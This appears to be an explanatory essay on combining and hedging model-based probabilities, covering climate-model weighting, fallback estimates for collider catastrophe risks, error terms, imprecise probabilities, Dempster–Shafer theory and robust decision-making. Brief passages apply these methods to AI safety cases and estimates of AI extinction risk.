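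Weights designed for many purposes tend to change projections less than weights designed for one. *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017) produced a single set of weights for the US National Climate Assessment, based on 12 features of the North American climate. The weights had a moderate effect on projected temperature and rainfall, partly because weighting for skill and weighting for uniqueness counteracted each other.

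They decided against a more elaborate method, which finds the combination of models that best fits the observations, allowing negative weights, and then transforms the results. That method reduced the average error by 30% compared with a simple mean. But the transformed models no longer conserve mass or energy, so they are hard to interpret as physical climates.

### Projected warming in CMIP6

Brunner and colleagues applied the approach of Knutti's group to global warming in the 33 CMIP6 models. They based half of each model's performance score on its temperature trend from 1980 to 2014, and the other half on the patterns and variability of temperature and air pressure. The trend was the diagnostic most closely related to future warming, but also the noisiest, varying about as much between runs of a single model as between models.

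The main test used 27 models from the previous phase, CMIP5, as stand-ins for the truth. This is harder than testing CMIP6 models on each other, although some models in the two phases are related. Weighting improved the median skill score by 12% to 22%, depending on the period and scenario, but it made the projection worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the method lowered its projection based on the stand-in's past, but the stand-in then warmed more than the unweighted average. Supporters of equal weights therefore worry about a real risk, though in this test it was smaller than the benefit.

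With weights based on actual observations, the best-scoring model got about four times its equal share, and the bottom three got less than a twentieth of theirs. The models that warm fastest scored poorly. Under the highest emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. The range with a 66% probability was 3.1 to 4.6°C, 13% narrower than without weights. Under a scenario with strong cuts in emissions, weighting lowered the average by only 0.1°C, to 1.0°C. Most of the narrowing came at the top of the range, since the lower end hardly moved.

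### Models that warm too fast

Two measures describe how strongly a model responds to carbon dioxide. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if the concentration doubles and stays there. The transient climate response is the warming at the moment of doubling if the concentration rises by 1% a year. The transient response is smaller because the deep ocean takes much longer to warm.

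Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest post by climate researchers, reports that 18% of CMIP6 models had an equilibrium sensitivity above 5°C and that more than a quarter were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. Evidence from past climates, recent observations and studies of physical processes pointed to a narrower range. Weighting models equally had worked reasonably well in earlier reports, largely because the models' range happened to agree with the other evidence, but in CMIP6 it no longer did.

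The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) therefore stopped relying on the simple average for global temperature. It combined three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to match observed warming, then averaged the result with the output of an emulator, a much simpler model set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 is 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario.

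That worked for global temperature, but researchers who study local floods or heat waves still need the output of full climate models. The guest post suggests using only models whose transient response is between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This reproduces the IPCC's assessed warming and drops about 40% of the models, whereas a similar screen on equilibrium sensitivity would drop 60%. Another option is to keep every model and examine its results at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when it reaches that level. This separates the effects of warming from its timing, which researchers still have to estimate.

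Screening works better for best estimates than for extreme risks. The IPCC's 90% range for equilibrium sensitivity is 2 to 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of a higher value. Weighting the CMIP6 models equally would raise that chance to 18%, and screening them on equilibrium sensitivity would reduce it to zero. The guest post recommends keeping the hot models for studies of unlikely but severe outcomes.

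### Second thoughts in 2026

Some of the evidence against the hot models now looks weaker. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that natural variability reduced warming between 1981 and 2014. Earlier studies judged models against that period, and the team calculates that those studies underestimated the transient response by about 0.3°C. Two of the team, Fischer and Knutti, helped develop the 2017 weighting scheme.

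They also compared the models with satellite measurements, available since 2001, of the sunlight Earth absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. The models closest to these measurements tended to warm more. Before any correction, temperature trends since 1981 implied a transient response of 1.2 to 2.2°C, while the satellite data implied 1.8 to 3.0°C. No model matched both records. Removing an estimate of natural variability didn't resolve the conflict, but using 2001 to 2024 for both records partly did. The team's revised range is 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4°C.

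In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to earlier estimates. Using observed warming through 2024, they put the transient response at 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C, only slightly higher than estimates using data to 2019. Their projections of future warming fall in the low to middle part of the CMIP6 range. The two teams' ranges overlap, and the teams disagree mainly about whether to correct the temperature record for natural variability and how far to trust the satellite comparison. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes Gyuleva as saying that other sources need to confirm the results. The article also reports that Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the correction for variability but wasn't yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test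 of models. That caution seems right, since a range derived from models that can't reproduce both records may be unreliable.

If Gyuleva's team is right, Brunner's weights were probably too low for the hot models, because half of each performance score came from the temperature trend over nearly the same period. The test against CMIP5 models might not have detected this. Models tend to simulate more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific, while the real ocean there cooled in recent decades. If this mismatch comes from an error the models share, no model used in place of the real climate would show the pattern that slowed the actual warming.

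### What has changed for CMIP7

Several decisions about CMIP7 should help people who weight models. Every center must supply a standardized description of its model, which should make shared components easier to spot. A new open-access tool will quickly compare each model with observations. Simulations of the past will run to the end of 2021, seven years longer than in CMIP6. A small set of experiments, the "assessment fast track," will come first so that the next IPCC report can use them.

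CMIP7 also has seven new emissions scenarios. Their designers now consider the highest CMIP6 scenario implausible, so CMIP7 models won't simulate the future behind the 3.7°C figure from Brunner's team. The first model runs took place in spring 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, with initial results expected before the end of the year. Those results will show whether so many of the new models still warm quickly.

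## Mixing a model's estimate with a fallback in case the model is wrong

The methods described so far divide all the weight among existing models. If every model omits the same cause of an event, no choice of weights can account for it. One remedy is to reserve some weight for the possibility that the models are wrong, and to use a separate estimate of the event's probability in that case, called the fallback estimate.

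Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued for this in the case of catastrophes that scientists calculate to be extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The calculation gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability a decision maker needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

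Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these two probabilities gives one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

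Making the report's figure smaller hardly changes this result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider. If that figure replaced one in a billion in the example, the total would still be one in a million.

As a rough guide to P(not A), Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Serious flaws should be more common than retractions, since many flaws never lead to one.

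Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure of one in a billion, but point out that almost any alternative is higher. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) describes the opposite case, an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the program had a bug, a reader would move back toward what they believed before seeing the model, perhaps 50%, or 90% if they know how often incumbents in Congress win. By the same reasoning, an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce the probability of a disaster by at most a factor of 100, provided that a flawed argument would leave the reader's earlier belief unchanged.

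### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues thought that the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty overlooked failures of background theory and plain mistakes in arithmetic. They split soundness into three conditions: the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculation is correct (C). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

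With values of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.95, P(A) is about 0.85.

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory didn't account for radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

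"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can be adequate for tracking an asteroid even though it is false. This gives P(A) a meaning even in the M-open case, where the probability that a model is exactly true would be zero.

Confidence in an argument with many parts requires great confidence in each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies structured arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy. One example, part of an argument about cyberattacks, is the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Seven components must all hold for the claim to hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts, which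 gives a lower bound on confidence in the claim even if the components aren't independent. It also requires about 99.3%, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future.

With lower illustrative values for the components, multiplying them gave 20% confidence in the claim. This doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm, because a slow response matters only if an attack occurs. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability of safety stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, but don't specify a function for combining them. The fallback formula is one option, but it needs a value for the chance of harm if the argument fails.

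### The collider arguments

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might produce "strangelets," hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into strange matter. Two teams of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without destroying the Moon or the stars. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that the team reviewing the risk for Brookhaven eventually gave upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over ten years, ranging from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ depending on the assumptions. Neither team said how confident it was in those assumptions, so Kent finds the bounds hard to interpret.

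The Brookhaven team at first described even a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent criticized this, the team withdrew such reassurances and relied on its theoretical arguments instead. It also acknowledged that all bounds based on observation could fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties, as Kent notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

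The other team used the rate of supernovas to derive a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the yearly chance of catastrophe, in about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of failure. They say this would easily overshadow the bound, which is true unless the yearly chance of catastrophe given an error is below about one in 1.5 million.

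Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) described a flaw in relying on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a long history without catastrophe even if most planets had been destroyed. The survival of other planets and very old stars doesn't have this problem, so it still limits how large the risk from strangelets and black holes could be. It can't limit the risk of vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it happen elsewhere first.

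Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date to put an upper limit on the risk of vacuum decay. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in 1.1 billion years on average. By their reading of the Brookhaven report, natural collisions that could cause one are at least 1,000 times as frequent as a collider's, so they put the collider's risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

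Kent found errors in the correction too. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that a planet's formation date is informative only if the catastrophe would also have prevented the planet from forming, which isn't true of strangelets or asteroids. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, and Tegmark and Bostrom, who thank Kent for spotting loopholes, use the formation date mainly for that case in the extended version of their paper. Kent also objects to the factor of 1,000, because it is only 10 under the Brookhaven report's most conservative assumptions. A factor of 10 would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰, and nobody had shown that those assumptions were unlikely enough to ignore.

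This history supports a fairly high P(not A) for safety arguments of this kind. But the flaws weakened the bounds without giving any reason to think the collider was dangerous, so P(X | not A) could still be tiny.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

The best way to reduce the unexplained remainder is to add arguments that would still hold if the main one failed. Giddings and Mangano did this for the Large Hadron Collider in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). The usual argument from cosmic rays had a gap, because black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they might pass through the Earth, while some made in a collider could be slow enough to stay.

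They begin with the standard theory, which predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly, and then suppose that it is wrong. Many of the black holes would start with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have survived, so charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, although the two processes depend on similar quantum principles.

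Giddings and Mangano then suppose that this happens as well. How fast a stable, neutral black hole grows depends on the distance below which extra dimensions change the strength of gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, growth inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Together, the two ranges cover every possible distance. Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

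If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is one in a million. But if there is a 0.1% chance that a single mistake would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a thousand. The combined risk therefore depends on how likely each argument is to fail given that the others have failed. The argument from electric charge is relatively unlikely to fail along with the one from evaporation, because if the quantum principles behind evaporation are wrong, black holes probably can't lose their charge either. However, the arguments from electric charge and dense stars both use cosmic-ray data, so a serious error in the data could weaken both.

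Ord and colleagues praised the use of several arguments but didn't think it settled the matter. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a number that low. A commenter on Alexander's post did argue for a low number. The theory that suggests colliders might make black holes also predicts that the black holes evaporate, so if the theory is nonsense, there is little reason to expect black holes at all.

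### Larger estimates

When the model's estimate isn't extreme, a fallback can raise or lower it. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of an accident and has a 60% chance of being sound.

| Fallback | From the model | From the fallback | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Two analysts who agree about the model and its reliability can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of more than three. If they don't specify a fallback, the formula only narrows the probability to between 3% and 43%.

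A model can be wrong in several ways, and it helps to list them separately because they can imply different accident probabilities. Suppose the 40% chance that the model is wrong consists of a 10% chance of an arithmetic mistake, a 20% chance that the model omits a cause of accidents, and a 10% chance that the danger it describes doesn't exist. If the accident probabilities in those cases are 5%, 30% and zero, they add 0.5, 6 and 0 percentage points to the combined estimate. The implied fallback is about 16%, and the combined estimate is 9.5%.

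Sometimes a model's failure gives no information about the outcome. In Alexander's example, Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery. The lottery may be rigged, but it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance stays at one in a billion.

### Where a fallback can come from

One source for the fallback is a reference class, the record of similar cases. It uses real outcomes, but the analyst has to decide which cases are similar. The fallback for Alexander's election model is 50% if the class is all candidates and about 90% if it is incumbents.

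The fallback estimate can also come from a simpler model. For example, an analyst might back up a detailed accident model with a constant rate estimated from past accidents. The simpler model has fewer parts that can be wrong, but it can miss the same things as the detailed one. If the detailed model leaves out a new cause of accidents, the constant rate will miss it too.

A survey of experts can draw on knowledge that no model includes. But respondents usually give an overall probability, whereas P(X | not A) is the probability of the event if the argument is unsound. Experts who trust the model will give answers close to its output, so the survey question should be how likely they would consider the event if they learned that the model had failed.

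The last resort is indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. The result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. With only "accident" and "no accident," the probability of an accident is 50%. Splitting "accident" into "minor accident" and "major accident" raises it to 67%, with 33% for a major accident.

Even a small default such as 1% can be far too high for a very specific claim. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), part of a dispute about whether the long-term future should dominate people's priorities. Another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell, had argued that a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent endless scenarios like this, such as a future in which everyone must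 listen to Christmas carols forever. Most of them are incompatible with each other, so most must have very low probabilities. Chappell answers that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that anyone who is very confident in a low probability is also ignoring model uncertainty.

Thorstad is right that a fallback needs an argument. But a fallback near zero needs one too, so Chappell's reply is persuasive when a claim is broad and has a plausible mechanism.

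### Objections to the formula

The fallback is itself a model, which may be very crude, and the formula is the mixture formula with two models. Including the fallback still helps, because an analyst who uses the main model alone gives no weight to the possibility that it fails. But the formula doesn't add any information about what happens when the main model fails.

Another objection is that the doubts never end, because the argument for using a fallback could itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues apply this objection to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that readers should simply accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate would fall from one in a million to about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

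That answers doubts about whether to use a fallback, but doubts about its size can raise the estimate. In the original example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the fallback should be one in ten instead of one in a thousand. The average fallback then roughly doubles, and so does the final estimate. Further layers of doubt can be ignored only if their probabilities shrink faster than the added risks grow.

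Double counting is a more practical problem. Suppose an analyst's equations give an accident probability of 2%, but the analyst adjusts it to 5% because a survey of experts gave 20%. This already gives the survey a weight of one-sixth. If someone else then treats the 5% as a pure model estimate and mixes it with the survey at weights of 60% and 40%, the result is 11%, and the survey's total weight is one-half. Mixing the original 2% with the survey would have given 9.2%. To avoid this kind of error, *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests that people report the probability they reach by their own reasoning separately from the one they hold after considering others' views. Modelers could likewise publish their unadjusted results.

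Finally, the formula may seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can be completely certain that this won't destroy the world, and the loss would be so great that even a tiny chance of it matters. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but it requires a judgment about which mechanisms are plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar worry about taking tiny risks seriously that it isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

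### Adding an error term

The fallback formula treats a model as either sound or unsound, but many models are always somewhat wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, published in 2001, allows for errors of any size. Oakley writes it as

Y* = η(X) + δ,

where δ is the discrepancy between the real quantity Y* and the model's output η(X). The analyst gives δ a probability distribution and adds it to the output. This works with a single model and doesn't require it to be true. If δ is zero with probability P(A) and otherwise has a wide distribution, the result is a version of the fallback formula.

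Suppose a model predicts that the pressure in a reactor's containment building will peak at 4 bar in an accident, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar from uncertain inputs. The building fails at 5 bar. If the peak pressure is normally distributed, the chance of failure is about 3 in 10 million. But suppose that in tests the actual pressure exceeded the model's prediction by 0.3 bar on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. Including that discrepancy raises the chance of failure to about 10%.

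For a rate, multiplying the model's output by an uncertain adjustment factor is often more natural. Suppose a model gives an accident rate of one in 100,000 per year, and the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower, with a 5% chance that it is more than ten times as high. If the factor has a lognormal distribution, the average rate is about 2.7 times the model's figure, because a true rate ten times that figure would raise the average much more than a true rate one-tenth of it would lower it. The method that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI systems also lets analysts adjust confidence in a claim by a factor, for example to reflect doubts that remain after review.

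Oakley says that a discrepancy term can fully account for structural uncertainty, but only with suitable data. For example, if doctors have recorded how patients fared one and two years after treatment, an analyst can compare those results with a model's predictions and estimate the model's error in later years. Oakley thinks the method is probably less practical for medical decisions because of the data it requires. The reactor example would have the same problem if all the tests used small-scale buildings. The analyst would then have to judge the discrepancy at full scale, and reducing its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3 bar would cut the estimated chance of failure from about 10% to less than 3%.

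## Declining to give a single probability

Using a fallback estimate or an error term still produces a single probability, and someone has to judge how large that estimate or term should be. Some philosophers and risk analysts think a few related models with known flaws can't justify a single probability, because a weighted average of them is more precise than anyone's knowledge supports. They would rather report a range, or look for a policy that doesn't depend on the exact probability.

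Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, argue against giving a single probability in hurricane insurance. Insurers buy forecasts of how often hurricanes will strike the US coast, and one leading supplier averages 13 models, some of which contradict each other. In one group of models, the quiet 1970s and 1980s were due to a natural cycle in the Atlantic, so a quiet period could return. In another, they were due to cooling by particles in the air, mostly from volcanoes, and the forecast is for more hurricanes. An insurer who sees only the average can't tell that the models conflict on this.

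Standard decision theory makes no use of disagreement between models. If two models both give an event a 5% chance, the average is 5%, and it is also 5% if one gives 0.1% and the other 9.9%. There is also little evidence for setting the weights. Usable hurricane records cover at most 120 years, but the British regulator requires insurers to limit their risk of failure to once in 200 years. Different ways of scoring the models can also give different weights. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes multiply it by a safety factor, which managers pick without any clear method.

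### Small errors in a model's equations

A British government program published local climate probabilities in 2009, on a grid of 25 km squares. Under medium emissions, for example, it gave a 50% chance that summer rainfall in central London would be 20% to 30% lower in 2080. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, argue that such figures aren't a sound basis for decisions. The underlying global model had a resolution of about 300 km. To allow for structural error, the project added a discrepancy term, which it estimated from the differences between its model and 12 others. The project acknowledged in its documents that this misses any error the models share, and called the estimate a likely lower bound. The critics worry more that the distribution is in the wrong place than that it is too narrow.

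A model whose equations are almost right can still give inaccurate probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) show this with an imaginary fish pond in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let u = x(1 − x). The model puts next week's value at 4u, while the true value is 3.92u + 0.32u². From the same starting value, the two never differ by more than 0.005 after one week, but the error compounds. Starting from 0.3, the model gives 0.448 after eight weeks and the true equation gives 0.345.

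Forecasters who are unsure of the starting point usually run a model from many nearby points and report the resulting distribution. In one trial with 1,024 starting points, the model's distribution after eight weeks didn't overlap the true one. Across 2,048 such trials, the model's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter, and in almost half they were about as bad as in the first trial. Frigg and colleagues call this the "hawkmoth effect," by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in the starting point changes the outcome.

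Frigg and colleagues also simulated a casino that takes bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead, when the two distributions still look similar. If the casino set fair odds from the model, it lost heavily to gamblers who had no better information. With £1 million in capital, none of the 2,048 simulated casinos lasted much beyond 40 rounds. The casino survived if it never priced a bet as though the event had less than a 20% chance. The prices of an event and its opposite can then add up to more than one, so they aren't probabilities. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a flawed model can't justify degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability.

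The casino's survival is weak support for that conclusion, because a casino with a large enough margin can survive with a poor model. This one took bets on 32 ranges of values at a minimum price of 0.2 each, so the prices added up to at least 6.4, compared with 1 for fair odds.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small structural differences sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, a European weather model forecast the landfall very accurately, while an American one predicted that the storm would go out to sea. But Nabergall and colleagues deny that mathematics shows such sensitivity to be normal. Frigg and colleagues rely on theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally unstable if some arbitrarily small changes to its equations produce qualitatively different behavior. A system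 can meet this definition even if the resulting errors are small, take a long time to appear or arise from only a few of the possible changes. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict its motions very well.

They also consider the pond example unrepresentative. One can add a small amount of any bounded function to the model and keep the one-week error tiny, so unsurprisingly some additions ruin the forecast. Nobody has shown that the errors in real climate models resemble the one in the pond example. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, respond that these criticisms fail and restate their view that structural error limits what unstable models can forecast.

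The pond example shows that a small error can ruin a probability forecast, but not that it usually does, so Nabergall and colleagues seem right to want evidence case by case. But they also call regional climate forecasts particularly difficult, partly because global models represent mountains and coasts coarsely, and this is a reason to doubt the 25 km probabilities even without the pond example.

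### Ranges that widen with the stakes

One alternative, imprecise probability, represents uncertainty by a set of probabilities, usually a range. A single range can make people far too cautious if it is wide or leave out real doubts if it is narrow, and the same range applies to trivial and grave decisions. The confidence approach, which Brian Hill developed and Roussos and colleagues adapted to sets of models, uses several ranges, one inside another.

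The analyst starts with the most precise claim that seems acceptable, such as "the probability is 0.007," and widens it in steps. Confidence can't fall as the range widens, because the wider claim is true whenever the narrower one is. The analyst then sorts the ranges by confidence level, such as low, medium or high. The decision-maker rates the stakes from 0 to 1 and sets a general policy on how much confidence each level of stakes requires. The decision-maker then uses the narrowest range at the required confidence level.

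In their example, an insurer sells one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models give probabilities from 0.0061 to 0.0092. The insurer starts with the best-scoring model, at 0.0070, and adds the others in order of their scores. It must hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs $5,000 a year, so its minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payout. To choose a probability from the range, it uses maxmin expected utility, a rule that picks the option with the best result under the least favorable probability. For an insurer, the least favorable probability is the highest in the range.

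| Confidence required | Narrowest range | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Medium | 0.0068 to 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High | 0.0061 to 0.0091 | $5,910 |

The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75, because this policy is its whole business but nobody's life depends on the decision. Its general rule requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, so it charges at least $5,760. The weighted average of the models is 0.0072, which would give $5,720, and doubling that probability for safety would give $6,440. The differences look small because the cost of the reserve makes up most of each price. If 20 policies shared that cost, the three minimum prices would be $1,010, $970 and $1,690.

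Several steps require judgment. For example, the modelers doubted one model because it was built for a different region, so the insurer moved the boundary between medium and high confidence to keep any decision from depending on it. This raised the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910.

The example is also easy, because the highest of the ten probabilities is only about 1.5 times the lowest. Roussos and colleagues accept that if the models are unreliable, even the full range of their results may deserve only low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need a wider range than any the models support, in the extreme case from 0 to 1. With that range, the insurer would have to price the policy as if the hurricane were certain, charging $105,000 for a payout of $100,000.

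### Belief and plausibility

Evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, is another alternative, which separates the evidence for an event from the evidence against it. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006) explain its appeal in *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*. Suppose engineers know only that a reactor's containment building will fail at some pressure between 4 and 8 bar. Giving every pressure in that range the same probability implies a 50% chance that the building fails below 6 bar, which is more than the engineers know. With evidence theory, they can state the range without assigning probabilities within it.

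*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends declining to give a single probability for catastrophic risks from AI. Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die with only three faces seen, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four faces could have one. The difference, 3/6, represents ignorance about the unseen faces. Giving a single probability requires an assumption about those faces. The probability is 1/3 if they have stars in the same proportion as the seen faces, and 5/12 if each is as likely to have a star as not.

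Lohn divides an expert's view of a possible catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out the ignorance. An expert who tells a policymaker 25% could therefore mean very different things. The expert could have no ignorance (C = 0.25 and N = 0.75) or almost no evidence either way (C = 0.001 and N = 0.003).

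In one study, a group concerned about AI put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the belief against it (N) was 0.4995 for the skeptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for these values, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs in extinction differed too.

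Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur and, separately, how certain they are that it won't. Policymakers could instead ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The aim is to understand and communicate the risk better, and Lohn doesn't claim that the answers will be more accurate than probabilities.

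The questions are easier to defend than the arithmetic for combining the answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what remains, which gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Neither rule is appropriate if the experts have read the same articles. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming.

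Lohn also suggests that high plausibilities may motivate more aggressive action on AI. But any scenario nobody has studied has a belief of zero and a plausibility of one, so a high plausibility alone is a poor reason to act.

### Policies that work under every model

Robust decision-making starts from the available policies instead of the probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed it for long-term planning under deep uncertainty. The analyst runs each policy through many models and assumptions, and looks for one that does acceptably in all of them. The analyst then searches for conditions in which that policy fails, and can change the policy to cover them or tell the decision-maker which ones to watch for.

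Suppose a coastal town can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with foundations strong enough for the town to raise it later. Three models of sea level give different total costs, counting construction and expected flood damage. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the town can't afford more than 40.

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 12 | 15 | 60 |
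| Expandable wall | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| High wall | 30 | 30 | 31 |

The low wall is cheapest under models A and B but unaffordable under C. The other two are affordable under all three models, and the expandable wall never costs more than $4 million above the best choice. The analyst then looks for ways the expandable wall could fail. If the $35 million figure assumes that the town can raise the wall within five years, and a ten-year delay would bring the cost to $55 million, then the plan depends on noticing sea-level rise early and building quickly, which an average of the costs would not have shown.

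The search covers only the models and assumptions that someone put into it. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when they rest on the best estimates of real quantities than when they rest on results that are optimal only within an imperfect model. A wall that is affordable under three models of sea level could still fail because of a storm pattern missing from all three.

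### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that people who decline to state weights still act as if they had them. On average, the expandable wall costs less than the low wall only if model C has a weight above about 14%, and less than the high wall only if that weight is below roughly three-quarters. A town that chooses the expandable wall is acting as if the weight were between those values. If its officials thought model C had only a 5% chance of being right, they would be paying more for the extra protection than they thought it was worth, unless they put a special value on avoiding an unaffordable loss. This is another form of Draper's reply to Cox. But the example also shows an advantage of the robust approach, because the officials have to defend only a broad range of weights.

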